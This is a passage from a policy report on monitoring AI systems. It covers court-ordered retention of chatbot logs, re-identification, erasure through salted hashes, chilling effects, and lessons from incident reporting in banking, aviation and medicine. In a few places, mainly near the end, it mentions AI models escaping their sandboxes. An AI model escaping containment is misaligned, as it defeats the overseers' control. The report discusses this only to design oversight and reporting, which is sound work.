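Governments may later want to open sealed identities for lesser offences, or to find a journalist's source. Changing the rules for an existing mechanism is much easier than building one. When Ruiz, the provider and the hospital are in three different countries, it is also unclear which country's courts should decide whether to open the seal. If a criminal verified their identity with a stolen passport, opening the seal identifies the victim of the theft.

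### Conversation logs attract outside demands

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and crimes, and operators keep some of these conversations to detect misuse. Once the records exist, others can demand them for reasons unrelated to safety.

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make the company preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI did not commit to this. On 13 May, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user's request or a privacy law called for deletion.

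According to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), the order covered ChatGPT's free version, its Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions and most software customers, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions. It did not affect customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had no data of theirs to keep. The company appealed. Meanwhile, it stored the data separately, allowed only a small legal and security team to access it, and audited that access.

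The parties agreed to end the arrangement in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). The duty to save new chats stopped on 26 September, after about four and a half months. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites the news organisations had listed. OpenAI may therefore still have a copy of a conversation about a diagnosis that a patient in Ohio deleted in June 2025.

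The news organisations also obtained a sample of 20 million chats from the logs that OpenAI keeps in the ordinary course of business. OpenAI had offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats, but in January 2026 a district judge upheld the order to produce the whole sample. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards that satisfied the court: the sample was a tiny part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited how the plaintiffs could use the data.

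In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, according to the AI litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that the logs predated OpenAI's filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text.

The dispute also shows that protecting users can damage the evidence. In July the news organisations asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had deleted or compressed billions of chats and had redacted the sample so heavily that it became "unusable" (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes the same process as masking private information and preventing the newspaper from copying irrelevant chats.

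Operators can limit the damage to privacy by keeping transcripts apart from account details, requiring two people to approve each search, and recording who read what. But a court can override a company's promise to its users. A zero-retention agreement protects users much better, though it leaves nothing for someone investigating an attack.

For lawsuits, operators could adapt the approach that Ezell and colleagues recommend for investigations, and extend a short retention period only for the relevant transcripts. The list of named websites in the 2025 settlement works in roughly this way. Courts could start with such a list, but they would sometimes lose evidence that nobody had thought to request.

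### How people reappear in pseudonymised logs

Pseudonymisation replaces names with codes and stores the key separately. It hides people's identities from casual readers and lets an analyst follow one user's activity without learning who the user is. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) encourages it but still treats the result as personal data for anyone who can reverse the coding.

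The text of a log often identifies the user even when the name has been removed. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Within days, reporters had identified one woman from her searches for local services and for people with her surname. Chatbot conversations usually contain far more personal detail than searches.

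AI has also made it easier to re-identify people. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer facts such as each person's location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. Inferring such facts is easier than finding someone's name, but a few of them together can single out one person in a large group. Today's models are probably better at making these inferences. Sidhu and colleagues also warn that pseudonymised monitoring data remain vulnerable to such attacks.

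The bank's log has the same weakness. Its entry for the disputed mortgage contains no name, but the loan officer explained the override by noting that the applicant had moved between wards of one hospital and had nine years of payslips. A colleague at that hospital could probably identify the applicant. The bank could replace free-text reasons with a fixed list of options, such as "job change with same employer", and keep the full explanation in the customer's file. An investigator would then need permission to open that file as well to read the officer's full explanation.

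### Erasing an entry from a permanent log

The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Article 17 also gives people a right to have their data erased. A tamper-evident log seems to make erasure impossible, because removing one entry changes every hash that depends on it.

The conflict is smaller while a law requires the log. Article 17 exempts data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or handle a legal claim, so the bank can refuse to erase a mortgage decision during the retention period. The conflict is harder to resolve once that period ends, or if the operator has logged more than the law requires.

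The usual solution is to keep personal data out of the permanent log. Let m be the sensitive part of an entry, such as the family's income and score, and let s be a salt, a random 32-byte number that the bank generates for that entry alone. The log stores only the hash of the two together,

c = H(s ‖ m).

The bank keeps m and s in an ordinary database. To prove what the log recorded, the bank shows both to an auditor, who recomputes c and checks that it is in the log.

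To erase the entry, the bank destroys m and s, including all backups. It leaves c in place, so every later hash still matches and the proofs for all other families still work. Nobody can recover the family's score from c. Salts for a million decisions a day add only 32 megabytes daily, or about 12 gigabytes a year.

The salt is essential because attackers can guess short inputs. If the bank hashed only a nine-digit national identity number, an attacker with one modern graphics card could test all billion possibilities in about a second. With a secret random salt, the attacker would also have to guess the salt, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

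Alternatively, the bank can encrypt each applicant's entry with a separate key, store it in the log, and later destroy the key. Until the key is destroyed, the data is harder to lose by accident because the log holds a full copy. But the encrypted text remains afterward, and somebody who kept it might read it decades later if the encryption turns out to be weak. The salted hash is safer in this respect because it is only 32 bytes long, too short to hold a family's payslips.

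Regulators accept this approach only in part. In its 2018 guidance on blockchains, the French data-protection authority, CNIL, said that deleting the key or the underlying data can make what remains practically inaccessible and so come close to the effect of erasure, but it did not call the two the same. In draft guidelines from April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, treats hashed and encrypted personal data as still personal and wants designers to make sure from the start that they can erase the data or make it anonymous on request. A bank that destroys a strong salt and every copy of the data therefore has a good argument that this amounts to erasure, but regulators have not given the method general approval.

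Outside witnesses are in a safer position. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. A regulator or auditor that holds only the root of the bank's hash tree should easily qualify as such a recipient.

A lending manager could also use erasure to destroy evidence, by deleting the salts of embarrassing decisions and claiming to be protecting the applicants' privacy. The bank should log every deletion, with its date, its legal ground and the two people who approved it, and suspend deletion for all affected entries once someone reports a problem. It could also give the family a copy of m and s before destroying its own. If the family later sued, they could prove what score the bank had recorded, even though the bank could no longer read the entry. But no one can prove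 that the bank kept no secret copy, and a researcher looking for discrimination would still lose that case from the data.

### Whether monitoring deters honest people

Keeping records causes some harm even if none leak. A journalist may avoid asking a chatbot about an extremist group, or a patient about a stigmatised illness, because someone might read the question. Most of the evidence for such chilling effects comes from studies of government internet surveillance.

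Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) studied monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Views fell by roughly 20–30%, depending on the measure, after Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013 revealed the extent of the US National Security Agency's online monitoring. Reading these articles was legal, so most of the people who stopped reading them had probably done nothing wrong. Other news could explain part of the fall, although Penney compared the articles with less sensitive ones to reduce this risk. Marthews and Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* followed 282 Google search terms in eleven countries over the same period. Searches that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government also fell, but by only a few per cent.

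Surveys suggest that some people share less when they worry about surveillance or privacy. In late 2013, PEN America surveyed more than 520 American writers. About 16% said they had avoided writing or speaking on a topic because of surveillance, and 24% had avoided topics in calls or emails. The most worried writers may have been the most likely to respond. In a national survey of American patients that Campos-Castillo and Anthony (2015) analysed, 13% said they had at some time withheld information from a health professional because of privacy or security concerns.

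Research on employees deals more with stress and performance than with whether monitoring silences people. Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 workers. They found that electronic monitoring was associated with slightly higher stress (a correlation of 0.11) and had almost no relationship with performance. Tracking loan officers' every click therefore probably won't improve a bank's lending decisions.

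None of these studies tested AI logs or identity checks. People may worry less about a company than about a spy agency, or they may worry more because they tell a chatbot things they would never type into an encyclopaedia. Even a small deterrent effect could outweigh the benefit of checking everyone. If a provider has 1,000,000 users, 100 of them attackers, and an ID requirement drives away 1% of the honest ones, it loses about 10,000 people while trying to stop 100. These figures are invented, but they suggest why providers should ask for identity only when someone wants a dangerous capability. Forrester expects some users to respond to ID checks by moving to other providers or running their own models, where nobody would monitor them.

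Dissidents need accounts that aren't linked to their names, and a promise that the company won't use misuse logs for other purposes. Employees need limits on what their employer can read, because in ChatGPT Enterprise the employer's administrators decide how long to keep conversations. These measures reduce the risk, but users can't check that a company follows its own rules, so some will stay silent whatever it promises.

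### A proportionality test for the bank and the security firm

EU courts ask whether a measure that limits a right has a legitimate purpose, is necessary for that purpose, and goes no further than it must. Operators can turn this test into five practical questions and ask them separately for each kind of record. The answers below are one reasonable way to apply the questions to the bank's loan scorer and the flaw-finding model that Ruiz's firm uses.

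| Question | The bank's loan scorer | The security firm's flaw-finding model |
|---|---|---|
| What is the purpose? | To find and correct unfair or faulty lending decisions | To keep attackers out and trace tests outside the agreed targets |
| Is the record necessary? | Yes for each decision; no for tracking staff's every click | Yes for writing exploits; no for explaining what a patch fixes |
| What is the least data that works? | Score, model version, reviewer, coded reason and a salted hash of the application data | Proof of certification, a pseudonym, a sealed name, and each tool call with its target |
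| What is the shortest useful time? | Until the deadline for discrimination claims has passed; then the bank destroys the salts | 30 days for full transcripts and a year for tool calls, unless an incident requires longer |
| Who controls access independently? | Compliance staff outside the lending department, with an outside auditor checking their searches | Two of three outside keyholders, who open a name only on a court order |

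The bank already knows who its applicants are, so an anonymous credential would add little to their privacy. Most of the privacy gain comes from keeping their details out of the log. The hardest question is how long to keep identifiable entries. Keeping them for more than six months exposes applicants to a leak for longer, but it is justified here because the entries provide evidence of bias, which mainly benefits the applicants themselves.

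The identity check is the main intrusion for the security firm, and the provider can avoid much of it. Ruiz's firm has to give its name so that the provider can hold someone responsible under the contract, but the provider doesn't need Ruiz's passport. Her pseudonym shows the provider that the same certified tester made 40 requests, and the firm can identify her if one of them goes wrong. If the firm itself is under suspicion, a court can use the sealed name to identify her.

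The firm's transcripts may also contain data about people who never used the model. A test of a hospital server, for example, may bring up patients' records, which would then sit in the provider's logs. The tools should remove such data before they return results to the agent. If they can't, the firm should stop the test once it has shown that the records are exposed, and the contract should require the provider to delete any records it received.

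Operators shouldn't be the only judges of their answers, because extra data often has commercial value to them. The GDPR already requires an organisation to assess the impact in advance when its use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk, and to consult the regulator if it can't reduce that risk enough. The bank and the AI provider could publish the five answers from that assessment, with security details removed. A refused applicant or a worried tester could then challenge an answer, such as the retention period, before any data leaks.

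## What have similar duties achieved in banking, aviation and medicine?

These duties reduce privacy, which is easier to justify if they prevent harm. The AI versions are too new to have produced results. But banks have identified customers and reported suspicious payments for decades, and airlines and hospitals have long collected reports of accidents and mistakes.

### Banking

The closest precedent for identity checks on AI users is the US Bank Secrecy Act, which Congress passed in 1970 and has expanded several times. Banks must verify their customers' identities and report suspicious activity and cash transactions above $10,000 to FinCEN, a Treasury bureau. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports in one year.

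Compliance takes a larger share of a small bank's budget than of a large bank's. Congress's audit agency, GAO, studied eleven banks and estimated that in 2018 compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Identity checks made up 29% of the cost on average, and reporting another 28%.

The best-known estimate of what anti-money-laundering rules achieve comes from Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), which concluded that they affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost over a hundred times what authorities recover. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the underlying figures: about $3 billion recovered each year out of $3 trillion, and more than $300 billion in compliance costs.

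All of these numbers are open to dispute, and Pol concedes that the data are too poor for a definitive finding. RUSI's *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken* cites a lower estimate of compliance costs, just over $200 billion in 2023. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) gives a United Nations estimate that criminals launder $800 billion to $2 trillion a year. Even at the low end of that range, the same $3 billion is still only about 0.4% of the total. The bigger weakness is that the amount recovered doesn't reflect crimes that the rules deterred, which nobody has measured.

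FinCEN points instead to how often investigators use the reports.

| Measure for fiscal year 2025 | FinCEN's figure | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| New criminal cases at the tax agency whose main subject appeared in a report | 88.6% | People who handle a lot of cash appear in reports whether or not the reports help |
| New criminal cases at the tax agency that began with a report | 11.7% | Some might have begun anyway |
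| Active FBI investigations of complex financial crime with a linked report | 38.8% | A link doesn't mean that the report mattered |
| Surveyed users who found the data valuable | 91% | About 1,400 people answered, and FinCEN warns of a low response rate |

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, estimates that the tax agency carried out about 2,631 criminal investigations that year. If so, about 300 began with a report, or one for every 85,000 reports FinCEN received. This ratio somewhat understates how useful the reports are, because other agencies use them too and an old report may help years later.

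Investigators probably never look at most cash reports. According to GAO, banks and other firms filed roughly 167 million of them in fiscal years 2014–2023. Law enforcement opened about 5.4% of these through FinCEN's search portal (Reg Report, *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports*, 2024). That share may understate their use, since about 96% of searches in 2025 ran through agencies' own connected systems. The $10,000 reporting threshold has not changed since 1972, and adjusting it for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% a year.

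More suspicious transaction reports don't reliably lead to more convictions for money laundering. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, compared reports in EU countries from 2006 to 2014 with convictions over the following years. More reports initially seemed to go with more convictions, though each extra report added less. The relationship disappeared once they accounted for lasting differences between countries and the general trend over time. Their conviction data have gaps, so a small effect remains possible.

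One explanation is defensive reporting. In a theoretical model that Jensen and colleagues describe, banks that face large fines for reporting too little file many low-value reports, which make the useful ones harder to find. Banks also get little feedback on which reports are useful. Law enforcement agencies usually don't record this, so FinCEN can't tell the banks, according to MeriTalk.

A bank's compliance programme can also look adequate on paper and achieve little. The Regulatory Review recounts that TD Bank, which had such a programme, pleaded guilty in October 2024 after failing to monitor $18.3 trillion of transactions over ten years. Other banks avoid trouble by dropping risky customers. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) notes that this cuts people in some of the poorest countries off from finance.

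*How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025), which seems the fairest assessment, found no evidence that money laundering is declining or getting harder, but some evidence that the system helps the authorities pursue criminal enterprises. Similarly, identity checks on AI users may well help investigators trace known attacks more often than they prevent attacks.

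Reports are much more effective when they concern a specific theft and somebody can act on them immediately. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program helps victims of online fraud trace their money. In fiscal year 2025 the programme received reports of $362.6 million in losses, and its partners froze about half of that amount. These cases are easier than ordinary laundering cases because the victim knows which payment to look for.

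### Aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, but only that airline's pilots heard about it. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how the crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has collected confidential reports of mistakes and close calls from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others since 1976.

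The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, gives reporters limited immunity. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the conditions. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
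- the pilot reported it within ten days.

A pilot who accidentally strays from an assigned altitude has a good reason to file a report, while one who deliberately breaks the rules gains nothing by filing one.

The FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA runs it, so people don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They may phone the person who filed it, but they remove identifying details before the report enters the public database, and they destroy the original.

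The reports are cheap to process. NASA's *Supporting Statement* puts the cost at about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 for each of the approximately 126,000 reports expected in 2025. Airlines forward about 85% of the reports from their own staff. However, in an older InvestigateWest article, the system's director complained that funding had been flat since 1997, even though reports were arriving in record numbers. About ten part-time experts were reading them at the time.

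NASA calls the number of accidents the system has prevented "unknowable", but says reports contributed to particular changes, such as the 1981 rule against distracting conversation in the cockpit during critical phases of flight, and the development of collision-warning equipment. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) goes further, crediting the system with contributing to a 95% fall in commercial aviation deaths over two decades, but aircraft, training and warning systems also improved.

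Reports also achieve nothing if nobody acts on them. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then found 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial planes near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. In 85 of these, about two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically, according to WFDD. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time", FlightGlobal reported.

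Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that pilots and controllers had reported many of the problems behind the collision, such as helicopters flying too high. FAA rules required a yearly review of the helicopter routes, but the agency couldn't produce a record of one. The agency also failed to act on recommendations from its own local controllers, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*.

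Flight recorders, which airliners must carry, helped explain the crash. The tower told the helicopter's crew to pass behind the plane. The helicopter's own recorder showed that the crew never heard the words "pass behind that", because someone aboard pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds. The tower's recording alone would have suggested that the crew ignored an instruction. A second, independent log can correct the record of what an AI agent did in much the same way.

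The FAA removed that stretch of the route from its charts on 14 March, just over six weeks after the crash and three days after the NTSB's urgent recommendations. Years of reported close calls had not changed the route, but a single investigated accident did, probably helped by public anger.

### Medicine

Federal inspectors reviewed the care of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018 and found 299 harm events, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). They asked the hospitals about 266 of these events, and 49% were missing from every reporting and surveillance system. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* explains that staff often didn't regard an event as harm, because their hospital defined the word narrowly. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did record, and fewer still led to improvements.

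Even a legal duty to report did not ensure that hospitals told authorities about patient harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals reported only five of the 15 recorded events that federal or state rules required them to report, though this is a tiny sample. Recording inside hospitals does seem to have improved since the inspectors' 2012 report, which found that hospitals missed 86% of events, according to TechTarget.

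Doctors report even fewer of the side effects of drugs. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. Congressional auditors concluded in 1986 that fewer than 1% of medical device problems in hospitals reached the US regulator. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries.

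A few reports can nevertheless be enough if people know what to compare them with. By July 1999 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention knew of 15 babies who had developed a dangerous bowel blockage after receiving a new rotavirus vaccine, 12 of them within a week of a dose. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and hospitals normally treated about 51 babies in 100,000 for the condition each year. At that rate, about 15 cases would occur by chance in the week after a dose (1,500,000 ÷ 52 × 0.00051).

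Twelve reports were no more than chance would predict. But the agency knew that doctors report only some cases, so the true number was probably higher. It recommended suspending the vaccine while researchers investigated, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later studies confirmed the link. The reports were useful because the agency also knew the number of doses and the normal rate of illness, and knew that the reports undercounted cases.

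Hospitals also provide rare evidence on whether audit logs change behaviour. In the first seven months of 2018, access-monitoring software at one large medical centre flagged 444 employees who had opened patients' records without permission. Veeva's *The effectiveness of email alerting on reducing employees unauthorized access* reports that 219 of them got an email warning that night and the other 225 did not. Four (2%) of the warned employees offended again between 20 and 70 days later, compared with 90 (40%) of the others, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How email warnings can stop snooping hospital employees*.

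The software was monitoring both groups, so monitoring alone did little to stop people who had already snooped. Telling them quickly that somebody had noticed made the difference. A bank could do the same with a loan officer who opens a neighbour's file. But the trial covered only one hospital, and the published article calls the trial nonrandomised, although Veeva's summary describes random selection. Protenus' *On-the-Spot Intervention 95% Effective in Reducing Healthcare Employees' Unauthorized Access* also discloses that a co-author runs the company, which sells such monitoring. The trial can't show how many snoopers the software missed.

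### Data breaches

American states passed laws requiring companies to tell people when their data leaks, but did so in different years, so researchers can compare states with and without such a law. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6% on average. Bisogni and Asghari (2020), in *More Than a Suspect*, looked at 2005 to 2017 and also found a slight reduction. Complaints are an imperfect measure, because many victims don't complain or never learn who lost their data.

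It is harder to tell whether the laws prevent later breaches. Companies now disclose breaches they would once have kept quiet, so a rise in reported breaches could mean worse security or better disclosure.

Part of the benefit probably comes from what people do after getting the notice, such as freezing their credit. Similarly, a family that learns of a faulty loan score can ask the bank to reconsider. But members of the public can do almost nothing about a model that has escaped its sandbox, so notice of an escape has to go to somebody who can act on it.

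### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

Aviation reporting mostly deals with people who want to avoid accidents, whereas money launderers study the rules and adapt. Aviation is therefore the better guide to reporting an AI agent's mistakes, while banking is more useful for designing identity checks against attackers. Some of the conditions that helped aviation are hard to reproduce, though, even for reporting mistakes.

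NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) can keep a pilot's identity confidential because the pilot is one of many thousands. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a report of an unusual sandbox escape could identify the company, and perhaps the team, even without names. AI reporting laws also place the duty mainly on companies, while ASRS relies on individuals. An engineer at an AI company may fear the employer more than the regulator. NASA runs a similar system for railways, under agreements with the rail companies that can protect reporters from action by their employers. A confidential channel for AI staff would need at least the same protection.

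**Incident reporting needs people to read the reports.** A provider that handled a billion conversations a day and had to report one in 100,000 would send 10,000 reports a day, about as many as ASRS receives in a month. AI could sort them, but the AI readers that METR used on OpenAI's transcripts made serious mistakes, so people would have to check their work. Heavy fines for missed reports would push providers to send even more, as they seem to have done with banks. It is better to require few reports and pay enough experts to read them all.

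Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that a rising count of AI incidents could mean that systems are more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists are paying more attention. For self-driving cars, regulators can compare collisions with miles driven, because California makes companies report collisions and also records the mileage. Chatbots and agents have no obvious equivalent of a mile. Regulators could count conversations or tool calls, but a request for a recipe and a scan of a hospital server carry very different risks.

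Public AI incident databases also miss whole categories of failure. Gupta and colleagues found that several trading incidents were missing from these databases because financial firms report such failures to regulators in confidence.

A report about an airliner stays useful for years because the aircraft may fly for decades. AI models can change much faster. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by December. In the self-driving data that Abraham and colleagues took from a public database, incidents took an average of 170 days to appear. At that pace, many reports would describe a model that its provider had already replaced. They could still be useful if the new model shares the fault, as happened when Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 incident on later models, but somebody has to check whether it does. Reports therefore need to include the exact model version and arrive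 within days.

Sharing one model among many operators could be an advantage, because a fault leaves traces in many places and a single correction can reach everyone. Suppose the loan scorer should approve 60% of applicants from every district but approves only 57% from one. A bank with 200 applicants from that district can't tell this shortfall from chance, which typically moves its approval rate by about 3.5 percentage points. Twenty such banks have 4,000 applicants between them, and chance typically moves their combined rate by only about 0.8 points, so a three-point gap would be hard to dismiss.

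No single bank would have an incident to report, so the software company or a regulator would have to collect approval counts from all of them. Someone also needs the power to act on the result, a power ASRS lacks. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, argue that existing regulators could handle some of the risks that reports reveal, without new powers over AI. That is plausible for the loan scorer, because banks already have supervisors, but less plausible for a model that escapes during a test inside a laboratory, where no established regulator has a comparable role.
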